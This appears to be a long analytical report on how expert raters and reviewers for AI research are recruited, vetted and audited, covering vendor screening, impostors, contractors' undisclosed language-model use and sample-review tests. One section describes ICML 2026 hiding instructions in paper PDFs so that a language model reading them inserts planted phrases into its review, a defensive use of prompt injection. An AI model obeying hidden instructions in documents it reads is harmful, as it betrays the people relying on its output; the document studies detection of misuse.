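Only Tang and colleagues include the number of applicants in their description of recruitment. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a panel of 12 or 58 was chosen from hundreds of candidates or included everyone who replied. Rejected applicants did not rate the same work in any of the studies, so nobody can estimate how many competent people the criteria excluded.

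Readers also learn little about whether raters' claims about their qualifications were true. Reviewing experience is particularly hard to confirm because most reviews are anonymous. Tang and colleagues relied on a questionnaire for it and mention no further check, but they name 53 of their 55 reviewers on the title page, so anyone can look up those people's publications. Moussa and colleagues say they verified participants' publications, although one paper is a low requirement.

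A mean can make a panel sound more experienced than most of its members were. The reviewers recruited by Si and colleagues had a mean of 597 citations but a median of 287, because a few highly cited people raised the mean. The gap was wider among the 19 researchers who carried out the human-written ideas, who had published a mean of 15.3 papers but a median of 5. At least ten of them therefore had five papers or fewer, and the other nine must have averaged about 27 or more. Si and colleagues report both figures in a table, but they quote only the means when they describe these people as having a substantial research background. The average publication count that Wen and colleagues report for their 25 forecasters could mislead in the same way.

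Even an accurate profile of a reviewer may not show how much of the judgement was the reviewer's own. Tang and colleagues required reviewers to disclose their use of language models, and reviewers reported using one in 74.5% of the reviews. Most said they had used it to polish their writing or summarise, not to evaluate the paper, but a reviewer who relied on a summary may have missed problems that only a full reading would reveal.

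Several studies report inter-rater agreement, but the figures are less comparable between panels than they look. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues had no training or calibration session. When two of them judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. Two annotators working for Huang and colleagues agreed on 88.4% of yes/no questions about research plans. The percentages are similar, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.28 for the scientists and 0.77 for the annotators.

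Kappa is calculated as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The figures above imply a chance agreement of about 80% for the scientists and 50% for the annotators. The scientists accepted most criticisms as correct, so two people ticking "correct" at random, as often as the scientists did, would have agreed most of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates and gives 0.82 for the same judgements. The scientists agreed only 59.9% of the time on how significant a correct criticism was, a question with three possible answers.

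Dong and colleagues report two measures of how similarly reviewers ranked the systems, a Kendall's W of 0.69 and an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs of reviewers. With three reviewers, these are the same result on different scales, since (3 × 0.69 − 1) ÷ 2 is about 0.54.

### What a study should report

Comparisons between panels already affect published findings. Si and colleagues took their ideas from their earlier study, in which a different panel had scored the ideas before anyone carried them out. They compared those scores with scores from 58 new reviewers, whom they describe as coming from "a similar population". The average overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 out of 10 for the AI ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ideas.

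The much larger drop in scores for the AI ideas is good evidence that they turned out worse than expected, because a stricter panel should have lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount. Different tastes in the new panel could still explain part of the drop, and readers need details of both panels to judge how likely that is.

For readers to compare one study's experts with another's, each study should report:

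- the criterion in enough detail for someone else to apply it, including which publications counted, whether author position mattered and how many exceptions were made;
- how many people the researchers approached or heard from, how many they accepted and how many supplied ratings;
- which claims they checked, and how;
- medians and ranges for the people who supplied ratings, and how many ratings each person gave;
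- who matched the judges to the work, and how familiar each judge was with each item;
- payment, any connection to the AI system or the original research, and the results without the connected judges;
- how much the judges used language models;
- raw agreement, along with how often judges gave each answer.

The number of ratings per person matters because a few people can dominate a small study. Moussa and colleagues let each participant submit up to four ideas, and their table of professional experience counts evaluations instead of people. People with more than four years' experience gave 30 of the 46 evaluations, but the table does not show how many such people there were.

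Researchers also need to publish their scoring instructions, because the same score can mean different things under different instructions. A 6 from Tang and colleagues' panel, for example, is not equivalent to a 6 at ICLR, because they used ICLR's scale but told reviewers not to penalise short papers and to treat a well-tested hypothesis that proved false as a contribution.

Two panels with identical profiles and instructions may still apply different standards. Researchers can check this directly by having both panels rate some of the same papers, ideally including a few with known errors. Readers can adjust for one panel consistently scoring a point lower, but no adjustment will make the verdicts comparable if the panels rank the papers differently or one misses errors that the other finds.

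## How data companies vet experts, and how impostors and outsourced ratings are caught

Researchers can pay a vendor to find experts instead of recruiting their own. The vendor then decides who is qualified, and the buyer has to rely on the vendor's account of its methods. Vetting can include an application, a check of credentials and identity, an interview, a qualification test, a paid trial and continuing audits of finished work. People can cheat at any of these steps, or pass them all honestly and then have another person or a language model do the rating.

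### How Surge AI recruited 28 alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception. To compare the agents with people, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers supplied by the vendor Surge AI. Each researcher had worked in technical AI safety for at least one year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They earned $150 an hour and could spend up to eight hours on an idea, so pay for the 30 accepted ideas was at most $36,000.

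All the participants came from a pool of experts whose AI safety experience, identity and background Surge AI had already vetted. Each participant chose the failure they were most confident they could reduce, then described a training method on a web form, including its objective and data. They also had to confirm that they met the eligibility requirements. A participant could lie about this, but a buyer can check whether they meet the requirement for a previous paper, because papers are public.

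Every submission then went through automated checks for completeness, citations and whether the idea addressed the right failure. The process also included time tracking and a check for originality. Next, an expert other than the idea's author judged whether the idea followed the rules, was technically sound and used its cited papers properly. This reviewer could approve the idea, correct it, ask for corrections or reject it. After a rejection, a new participant took over the slot.

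Surge AI screened the 28 researchers to propose ideas. The second experts rated those ideas, and Chen and colleagues give no details of these raters' qualifications. The study did not test whether someone who can design a training method can also judge one, though that may well be true.

Chen and colleagues do not give pass rates for the pool or for the later checks. If the reviewers rejected a third of submissions, for example, Surge AI would have needed about 45 to get 30, and the 28 people could be the more successful part of a larger group. This matters to anyone who wants to repeat the recruitment or estimate how many such researchers exist.

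It is also hard to tell how much of each idea was the participant's own. Reviewers could make corrections themselves, and participants could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, as long as the concept was theirs. An originality check can find copied material, and a time record can reveal that someone submitted an idea after ten minutes, but neither shows who thought of the concept.

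For three of the seven failures that the researchers chose, no human idea improved safety without damaging the model's general abilities. A method scored zero unless it improved every one of the three to five benchmarks for that failure, and the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas. The results are therefore weak evidence of how competent the researchers were, but they show that a method could fail even after an expert approved it as technically sound.

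### Applications, credentials and interviews

The table lists the six steps in the order a vendor might use them. Some vendors combine steps or leave some out.

| Step | What the vendor checks | How someone could cheat | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Claimed degrees, jobs and publications | Exaggerate, or claim another person's record | That the claims are true |
| Credential and identity check | Documents and background | Use a stolen or borrowed identity | That the person can judge research |
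| Interview | Knowledge and ability to explain it | Get hidden help | That the person reads a long paper carefully |
| Qualification test | Performance on sample work | Get help, or let someone else take it | Who will do the later work |
| Paid trial | Quality of the first real tasks | Let someone else do them | That the effort will last |
| Continuing audit | Finished work, speed and computer activity | Let a language model decide | Whose judgement the rating expresses |

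凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows one applicant through several of these steps at Mercor. Katya, a former journalist who asked for a pseudonym, followed a LinkedIn post offering copywriting work at $45 an hour or more, but closed the page when it asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI system. She did the interview only after a message a few weeks later invited her to apply to Mercor. The AI system asked specific questions about her CV. Some weeks later, Mercor emailed an offer that required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. Her story includes no separate qualification test. The onboarding call for her second project was due 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

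Katya wrote and assessed chatbot answers, and Mercor may screen machine-learning researchers more thoroughly. But she was interviewed before her background check, which would be a weakness in screening any kind of expert. The interviewer based its questions on her CV, so it could test only whether she could talk convincingly about the experience she claimed. A well-prepared person could do that with someone else's CV.

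AI interviewers may also analyse applicants' pace, enunciation and filler words to judge how logically they think, according to *Humans in the machine*, a bianet article on the work of AI trainers. This seems a poor way to choose research raters, who mostly read and write, and it could penalise people speaking a second language. The validity that Sackett and colleagues found for structured interviews may not apply to an AI system that scores speech.

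According to bianet, some applicants with doctorates have complained online that they can see no pattern in who gets hired. These complaints are weak evidence, because people who fail an interview have a reason to think it unfair. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but that rate doesn't show how accurately it identifies qualified people, since a lottery could have the same rate. A vendor could support a claim of accuracy by publishing how well interview scores predicted the quality of people's later work.

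### Tests, paid trials and audits

A qualification test is harder to bluff through because the candidate has to produce something, such as a review of a paper. But if the candidate takes the test at home, another person or an AI system may have written the answer. The vendor can ask the candidate to explain the answer in a live conversation and can change the questions regularly. Both measures add cost, and a candidate who had help may still understand the answer well enough to defend it.

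In a paid trial, the vendor gives a new rater a few real tasks and checks them closely. This tests ability on the actual work, but raters know that the result decides whether they stay, so they may take less care later. To detect this, a vendor has to see the same person's work repeatedly. Surge AI had almost no chance to do so in Anthropic's study, where at least 26 of the 28 researchers contributed only one accepted idea.

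Continuing audits are meant to catch people whose work gets worse. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a contractor who had trained models for several companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Gold items would expose deliberately wrong answers quickly and random ones a little more slowly. A rater who guesses on ten gold items with two possible answers each has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right.

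Research ratings without an answer key are much harder to audit. The vendor can ask a second expert to rate the same work, but honest experts often disagree. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists choosing from three answers agreed on how significant a criticism was only about 60% of the time. A rater who answered at random would agree with an expert about 33% of the time. If a vendor compared ten ratings and required agreement on at least five, about 21% of random raters would pass and about 17% of honest experts would fail. Comparing more ratings would reduce both errors, but the vendor would have to pay two raters for each one.

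Monitoring software provides another kind of evidence. Workers on Outlier, a platform run by the vendor Scale AI, reported tools that could track activity and take screenshots, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. A person familiar with the company said the tools were meant to ensure accurate payment. Such records can show that an account was active and what was on the screen, but not who was at the keyboard or whether that person understood the paper.

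### Impostors who do good work

From November 2024, Mercor employees suspected that North Korean operatives were working for the company using stolen credentials, former staff told Forbes in *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). Some of them allegedly worked on projects for American AI laboratories, according to the Croatian version of the article, *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*. Mercor staff considered them among the best at coding tasks. One source said they worked up to 80 hours a week and delivered exceptionally good code. One of the first suspects was a trusted project leader, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion.

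These people seem to have had the ability to do the work, so a stricter test of ability would not have kept them out. Their employers still had reasons to care who they were. Former staff worried that operatives could see which kinds of training data AI companies value most, which the companies treat as a trade secret. A study that reported these raters' supposed degrees and publications would also be describing other people. And if several people share an account, its audit record averages their work, so a good score doesn't mean that each of them is competent. An 80-hour week could be a sign of sharing, though Forbes's sources did not say that it was.

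Interview recordings exposed some of the suspects. In one recording, a former employee expected to see the applicant working from home but saw what looked like an office, with several people wearing identical headsets. Another applicant's recording showed the same room from a different angle. ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant* describes a similar discovery by Huntress, a security company, in ordinary remote hiring. Two new employees had identity documents issued by the same police station one day apart, and someone had photographed both documents on the same phone within eight minutes.

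In both cases, investigators had to compare applicants with one another, because an interview or identity check of one applicant at a time would miss the connections between them. This comparison works only against groups that reuse rooms, phones or documents, so it would not expose someone who borrowed a friend's account.

Forbes reports that Mercor set up an anti-fraud team and now uses Persona, a company that verifies identities. Mercor says its detection systems are among the best in the industry. To assess that claim, a buyer would need to know how many impostors the systems miss and how many genuine applicants they reject.

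Stolen data can make identity checks less reliable. A breach at Mercor appears to have exposed identity documents and recordings of users' faces and voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. In the article, the head of Reality Defender warns that criminals could use the material to imitate people. His company sells deepfake detection, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but his reasoning is sound. Someone who holds both an identity document and footage of its owner has a better chance of passing a check that compares a live face with the document's photograph.

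The share of paid raters who are impostors is hard to estimate, because the available counts come from ordinary remote hiring and from companies that sell security services. Nisos, one of these companies, attributes more than 170,000 job applications to a single North Korean group in *People, Process, Personas*. The group received 76 offers between December 2024 and September 2025, or about one for every 2,200 applications. Anyone who applied for that many jobs would mostly be rejected, so the low rate doesn't prove that employers' identity checks worked.

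A vendor's own staff can also bypass the screening. A manager on Mercor's Anthropic account recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses, several former employees told Forbes. Mercor says it recovered the money. The work reportedly required doctoral-level computer science, and a former employee told Gazetteer SF that the manager's father, a computer scientist, did most of it. The father may have been capable, but neither he nor his son could judge that impartially. The scheme was discovered when someone noticed that Mercor had paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic, not through a check of the experts' work.

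### False reviewers at AI conferences

Impostors at conferences usually want to influence decisions on papers rather than earn wages. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 false reviewer and meta-reviewer profiles that OpenReview staff found during investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. In each scheme, a dishonest researcher registered under a real colleague's name, affiliation and publications, but with an email address that the impostor controlled. The programme chairs checked the publications and accepted the reviewer. The impostor then tried to get assigned to their own papers and praise them. Some created several false profiles to improve their chances.

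The publications were real and met the conference's criteria, but they belonged to somebody else. A higher publication minimum would not have helped, because an impostor could choose a colleague with a longer record. A work-sample test might not have helped either. The impostors intended to write dishonest reviews, but people who submit papers to AI conferences may be quite able to write a competent one for a test.

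Each of the 94 profiles had an email address that its holder had confirmed by clicking a link. Of these, 92 were at reputable universities and two used the domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create additional addresses, which can resemble another person's name. A confirmed address therefore shows that someone controls an account at the university, but not that the name on it is theirs.

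These impostors' suitable publication records, matching affiliations and confirmed university addresses all depended on the same stolen identity, so all three checks failed together, like the fully overlapping screens in the earlier example. A programme chair might mistake them for three separate reasons for trust.

Shah and colleagues recommend linking reviewers to their earlier papers through the account that submitted them. If a researcher reviews from the same OpenReview account they used to publish, an impostor would need access to that account, not just the researcher's name. This does not work for people who have never published on OpenReview, and those who have changed their email address may need a way to prove the connection. ORCID, which gives researchers permanent ID numbers, is not enough alone because it does not verify identities or prevent duplicate registrations.

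For newcomers, the authors suggest that an established researcher vouch for them and face consequences if the newcomer turns out to be fake. They also advise conferences to look closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline. Many of these will belong to honest first-time reviewers, so the date can be a reason to investigate someone but not to exclude them. Conferences should also recheck old lists, because many import the previous year's reviewers automatically and may invite an undetected impostor again.

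The 94 profiles include only those that investigators found, so they do not show how common the fraud is. They would be a tiny share of all reviewers for the more than 2,000 conferences and workshops that OpenReview serves. But only a few people review each paper, so a false reviewer assigned to the right one can do a lot of damage.

### Contractors who let AI do the rating

A real expert can pass every identity check and then ask a language model for the answer. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their work for doing this. Two of the three workers interviewed said they knew of dismissals. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Mercor, which employed two of the sources, said its contracts ban language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used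 one, according to IBTimes Australia.

If contractors copy a model's verdicts, the developer unknowingly trains its system on that model's preferences instead of people's. The copied ratings may also agree closely with one another because they come from the same source, so a vendor that judges quality mainly by inter-rater agreement could reward the people who cheated.

Contractors who audit others' work have to rely on judgement, because their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. They are told to consider the overall pattern of a person's work instead, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Warning signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and unusually fast work, but some people write repetitively or work fast without any help. On a project with 10,000 honest workers, wrongly suspecting just 1%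 of them would mean 100 false accusations.

The auditors may not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because the contractors could then hide it. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the accusation harder for an honest person to answer. The vendor could ask the contractor to explain a few of the disputed ratings, which would at least test whether they understand the work.

Writing style is also a poor guide to who made the judgement. A contractor who reads an answer carefully, decides on a score and then asks a language model to tidy the explanation breaks the rules and looks suspicious, even though the judgement is human. It is harder to catch a contractor who takes the score from the model and writes the explanation by hand.

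### How ICML enforced its rules in 2026

ICML let reviewers state which of two policies on language models they preferred. Policy A banned the models throughout reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use language models to understand a paper, find related work and polish a finished review. Even under Policy B, reviewers could not delegate their judgement, for example by asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A.

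In March 2026 the ICML organisers announced that they had found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that broke Policy A. The 506 people who wrote them had all agreed not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 398 of the 506 were reciprocal reviewers, and that ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so this penalty did not affect them.

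The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. They also removed from the pool 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. Some area chairs then had to look for replacements, and ICML warned that people whose papers it had rejected might stop responding.

The organisers detected the violations by hiding instructions in each PDF that a language model would read but a person would not normally see. The instructions told the model to include in its review two phrases that the organisers had picked at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked every match, because an honest reviewer might have noticed the hidden text and mentioned it in the review. ICML later put the chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at one in 10,000, and auditors who judge by style have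 no comparable figure.

This method produces few false accusations, but it misses many violations. It can catch reviews in which someone gave the PDF to a model and copied the result. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, the 795 detected reviews would imply about 1,000 such reviews in total. That estimate doesn't cover reviewers who used a model in other ways. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases.

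The 1% figure also understates how often people broke Policy A, because it is a share of all reviews, including those written under Policy B. If half of all reviews had come under Policy A, the detected rate among them would be about 2%. Reviewers under Policy B could break that policy by asking a model to judge the paper, but ICML did not use the hidden phrases to act against them. Since Policy B allowed reviewers to give the paper to a model, a phrase in the review would not have shown what they asked the model to do.

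ICML stressed that it was not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some of the 506 reviewers may have been excellent researchers, and some of the deleted reviews may have been accurate. The case is therefore evidence about whether qualified reviewers kept an agreement, and does not show that ICML's qualification criteria let in incompetent people.

Marie Soulière, who oversees editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, said the case showed that researchers need clear guidance on using AI, Library Learning Space reported. Clearer guidance might help where rules are vague, but unclear rules don't seem to fully explain this case, because these reviewers had explicitly accepted a rule that banned nearly all AI use. Some may have forgotten which policy applied, while others probably expected not to get caught.

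ICLR chose a different rule for 2026. Reviewers could use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Disclosure gives organisers useful information, but only about reviewers who are honest. ICML's rules also let its organisers assign some reviewers to Policy A or B at random, within the limits of what those reviewers had agreed to, and compare the results. That could show whether permission to use a language model changes the scores reviewers give. To learn whether it makes the scores better or worse, the organisers would also need an independent measure of how good each review was.

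## Testing candidates on sample reviews

A conference or vendor that doubts credentials can use a work-sample test instead. Stelmakh and colleagues tried this at ICML in 2020 and compared the people they chose with the roughly 3,000 reviewers ICML had recruited in the usual ways.

### The ICML 2020 experiment

The researchers advertised on mailing lists at five leading American universities, mainly to master's students and junior doctoral students. Anyone who wrote a strong review could join ICML's reviewer pool. Two hundred people responded, and 187 of them said which papers they would like to review. Each of the 187 received one of 19 anonymised papers, nearly always one they had asked for, with instructions to review it as if for ICML. Colleagues at research labs had supplied the papers, none of which had public reviews that a candidate could copy.

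After about a month, 134 people had handed in a review, so the test had removed 53 candidates before anyone marked the reviews. Dropping out probably reflects commitment, or a clash with exams, more than judgement.

Before marking, the researchers deleted the scores that candidates had given the papers, so only the written comments counted. For 14 papers, the people who wrote the paper assessed its reviews. Members of the research team read the reviews of 17 papers, and an outside expert helped with the other two. The markers did not know the candidates' publication or reviewing records. The researchers invited the 52 people whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them, and all of them accepted.

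At the conference, each of these novices served as a fourth reviewer on three papers, alongside three reviewers from the main pool. ICML had invited about two thirds of that pool based on their experience, their past reviewing or a meta-reviewer's recommendation. The others had nominated themselves, and needed two papers at leading machine-learning venues and experience of reviewing for a leading conference. Meta-reviewers then rated each review as below expectations (1), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3), without knowing which group the reviewer belonged to.

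| | Novices chosen by test | Invited reviewers | Self-nominated reviewers | Main-pool reviewers from the same five universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of reviews (1 to 3) | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| The same, only on papers that a novice also reviewed | 2.26 | 2.14 | 2.03 | 2.16 |
| Mean length in characters | 4,759 | 2,953 | 2,647 | 2,985 |
| Submitted a review by the first extended deadline | 92% | 79% | 84% | 76% |
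| Updated the review after the authors replied | 61% | 47% | 34% | 46% |

The novices led invited reviewers by 0.15, the equivalent of 15 in every 100 reviews moving up one grade, and led self-nominated reviewers by 0.24. The novices rated their own expertise lower than reviewers in the main pool rated theirs, but they were about as confident in their reviews and no harsher in scoring papers.

These leads are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Only 111 of the novices' reviews received a rating, and the tests treat each rating as independent, although the same person often wrote two or three of them. On papers that a novice also reviewed, the lead over reviewers from the same universities shrinks to 0.10. That comparison group has only 32 ratings, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

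### Whom the publication filters would have chosen

Stelmakh and colleagues also report that 13% of the 134 candidates and 12% of the 52 selected would have met ICML's requirements for self-nominated reviewers. The following table gives counts calculated from these rounded percentages, so the total of 17 who met the requirements could also be 18.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
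| Met both filters | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Failed at least one | 46 | 71 | 117 |
| Total | 52 | 82 | 134 |

The markers selected 35% of the candidates who met the filters and 39% of those who did not. If a strong sample review counts as competence, the filters would have passed 12% of the competent candidates (a sensitivity of 0.12) and 13% of the others (a specificity of 0.87). Choosing the same number of candidates at random would have worked just as well.

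With only 17 people in the top row, the true difference in selection rates could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points in favour of those who met the filters to nearly 30 points against them. Neither filter predicted selection any better on its own. About 23% of selected candidates met the publication requirement, compared with 24% of all candidates, and about 21% of each group met the reviewing requirement. Having published anything may have helped a little. Roughly 42% of candidates with a publication were selected, compared with 32% of those without, but this difference could also be due to chance.

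The candidates were also unusually alike. Almost all were students or recent graduates of five selective universities, and most were early in their careers. A publication filter might separate strong reviewers from weak ones much better among applicants to an open advertisement, some of whom have never read a machine-learning paper closely. In this group, though, the table shows that the filters would have excluded 46 of the 52 people the markers wanted.

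### Other explanations for the higher ratings

The novices received help that other reviewers did not. A senior researcher answered their questions, and the organisers sent them examples and extra reminders. Many of their first drafts discussed the authors instead of the paper, and the organisers asked them to correct this. The meta-reviewers therefore rated reviews that the organisers had already helped to improve. This also shows that several people can pass a sample review and still make the same basic mistake.

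Trials at medical journals suggest that training reviewers does little. In one four-year trial, described in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012), Houry, Green and Callaham randomly assigned new reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal to receive written guidance, either alone or with a senior mentor for their first three reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pools that trial with three others and finds no effect of training on review quality, although the results varied widely between trials. Cochrane, which publishes summaries of medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. The medical results are weak evidence against an effect of mentoring at ICML, because Houry and colleagues looked at reviews written after mentoring had ended, whereas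 ICML's meta-reviewers rated the reviews that the organisers had helped with.

The novices also had an average of 3.0 papers each, compared with 5.4 in the main pool, so they could spend more time on each one. Their papers suited them better, partly because they bid on more papers. They had asked for 99% of the papers they received, compared with 88% in the main pool, and a measure of similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own work averaged 0.88 for the novices and 0.77 for the main pool. Most of the novices were new to reviewing for a large conference. At NeurIPS 2020, first-time reviewers, who had taken no test, received slightly better ratings than experienced ones.

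Stelmakh and colleagues do not regard the lighter load as a flaw in the comparison, because they wanted to know whether junior people can add to the pool when organisers select them carefully, give them less work and mentor them. It appears that they can. But none of the 82 unsuccessful candidates reviewed for ICML, so the experiment cannot show whether the sample review picked the right people, and nobody can calculate the validity of the test. With the same mentoring and three well-matched papers each, the unsuccessful candidates might also have earned a 2.26.

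Selecting the 52 took the conference's workflow chair two to four days and the programme chairs a few hours. Mentoring them all took about half as much time as one meta-reviewer's job. Stelmakh and colleagues think a larger version could produce several hundred reviewers. At the 2020 rates, recruiting 500 would require about 1,800 candidates, 1,300 reviews to mark and 180 unpublished papers. If ICML received around 25,000 submissions in 2026, it needed at least 17,000 reviewers, so a test on this scale could add to the pool but not replace the usual recruitment.

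### Longer reviews and the people who mark them

The novices' reviews were two thirds longer than the main pool's, and length alone can raise a rating. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS 2022. They padded ten real reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating headings and summaries and copying in the paper's abstract. They gave each of 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review. The padding raised the average rating from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. The effect was largest when raters judged whether the review covered everything it should, although the padded versions covered nothing more.

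Meta-reviewers, who gave the ratings in the ICML experiment, were a little less susceptible. Padding raised their ratings by 0.39, or 6.5% of the scale's range. That is close to the novices' lead over invited reviewers at ICML, which was 7.5% of the range there, but the padded reviews were nearly three times as long as the originals, a much bigger difference than at ICML. The meta-reviewers in the NeurIPS trial also had not handled the papers, so they may have been easier to mislead. Length could therefore explain some of the novices' lead, but probably not all of it. Longer reviews can also deserve a better rating if the extra text contains real criticism.

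Marking a sample review has the same weakness, because a candidate who knows that markers like long reviews can write a long one. Markers could work from a list of points that a good review of that paper should raise, and give credit only for those points.

Marks for reviews are also noisy. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model that divides each rating into the quality of the review, the evaluator's general leniency or harshness, and a remainder peculiar to that evaluator and that review. If the variance in quality is 1, the variance in meta-reviewers' leniency is about 0.46 and that of the remainder about 1.47. The share of the variation in single ratings that reflects quality is therefore

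1 ÷ (1 + 0.46 + 1.47) ≈ 0.34.

Averaging the marks of several independent evaluators reduces the other two terms. The share due to quality rises to about a half with two evaluators, 0.6 with three and 0.8 with eight. Quality here means only what the evaluators' marks have in common, which includes a shared preference for length.

The ICML design reduced one source of noise. The same people usually read all the reviews of a paper, about seven on average, so a harsh marker affected those reviews alike. The rule that every marker must be impressed also loses some strong candidates, because one unimpressed marker is enough to reject them.

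Having authors mark reviews of their own papers adds another bias, because authors tend to prefer favourable reviews. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews, each made up of a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper, rated by the same author. The two reviews were similar in length and outsiders had rated them about equally, but authors rated the favourable one 1.4 points higher on average. Stelmakh and colleagues hoped that authors would be fairer when no acceptance decision was at stake, and found that authors' opinions matched the researchers' own. Still, authors can tell what a candidate thought of the paper even when the numerical score is deleted, so a test they mark may favour polite or generous candidates.

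### Papers with planted errors

An examiner can test a candidate by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the candidate finds. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* recommends using such test manuscripts to calibrate reviewers.

The largest body of results comes from the *BMJ* trial that Schroter, Black and colleagues designed to compare two kinds of training with none (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). Each of the trial's three papers contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers received the first paper before any training, the second two to three months afterwards and the third about six months later. They knew the papers were part of a study. Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008 that short training packages made only a slight difference to how many errors reviewers found.

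The trial's figures help to show how long a recruitment test would have to be, although the trial itself was not one. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer were equally able and every error equally hard to find, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the reviewers did differ in ability or effort. A standard formula puts the reliability of the nine-error score at about 0.55, meaning that just over half of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between people.

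One paper is not enough to judge an individual candidate. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target for tests, an examiner would need about 30 planted errors, or three to four such papers. The untrained reviewers took 108 minutes per paper on average, so the test would last between five and seven hours. Putting all 30 errors in one paper would be quicker, but the paper would not resemble a real submission.

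The errors also differ in importance. In the *BMJ* papers, reviewers found biased randomisation (a fault in how patients were allocated to treatments) more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. A simple count gives this fault the same weight as each of eight less visible ones. An examiner who wants reviewers to make sound recommendations should probably give more marks for finding errors that undermine the main result.

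Counting the planted errors that a candidate finds also rewards people who criticize everything. The examiner could deduct marks for false alarms, but real papers contain errors that nobody planted, so someone competent has to judge whether each unexpected criticism is right. This brings back the subjective marking that the planted errors were supposed to avoid.

Usable errors also take many attempts to produce. *FLAWS* used two language models to insert errors into computer-science papers from outside machine learning. Of these errors, 7% from one model and 32% from the other passed the checks. At those rates, 30 usable errors would take about 430 attempts with the first model or 95 with the second.

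Language models are now a serious threat to any planted-error test that candidates take at home. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system found 71. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used astrophysics papers as well as machine-learning work with 180 planted errors, and the strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of even the subtlest errors. The *BMJ* reviewers found around 30%. The studies used different papers, and Litvak did not count false alarms, but a candidate who uploads the test to a good model would probably outscore an honest expert.

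Every system in Litvak's study missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions he had created by deleting information from the paper. An examiner could plant more omissions, such as a missing control experiment, which are also realistic faults. Later models may well find them, though, so watching candidates take the test is a safer protection.

### Gold items with wrong answers

With shorter gold items, the candidate chooses between answers, so marking is automatic. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,858 items that could serve as a template, although they were built to test AI systems. Each item has two versions of a proposed machine-learning experiment, one faithful to a published paper and one with a deliberate flaw, such as tuning one method more than its rival or letting test data leak into training. The task is to say which design is sounder. The edit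 typically changes only 2% of a text of about 1,000 words.

To check the answers, the researchers had 92 people with graduate training in machine learning review a sample of 210 items. Based on these reviews, the researchers estimate that 86% of the full set is valid. In most of the disputed cases, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but considered the new version a legitimate alternative or a trade-off, so a capable candidate could be marked wrong for making the same judgment.

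Suppose candidates have an even chance of matching the key on the 14% of items that are invalid. A perfect rater would score 93%, and someone who is right 70% of the time on valid items would score 67%. Invalid items push everyone's score towards 50%, so the test needs about 35% more items to separate these two people as reliably.

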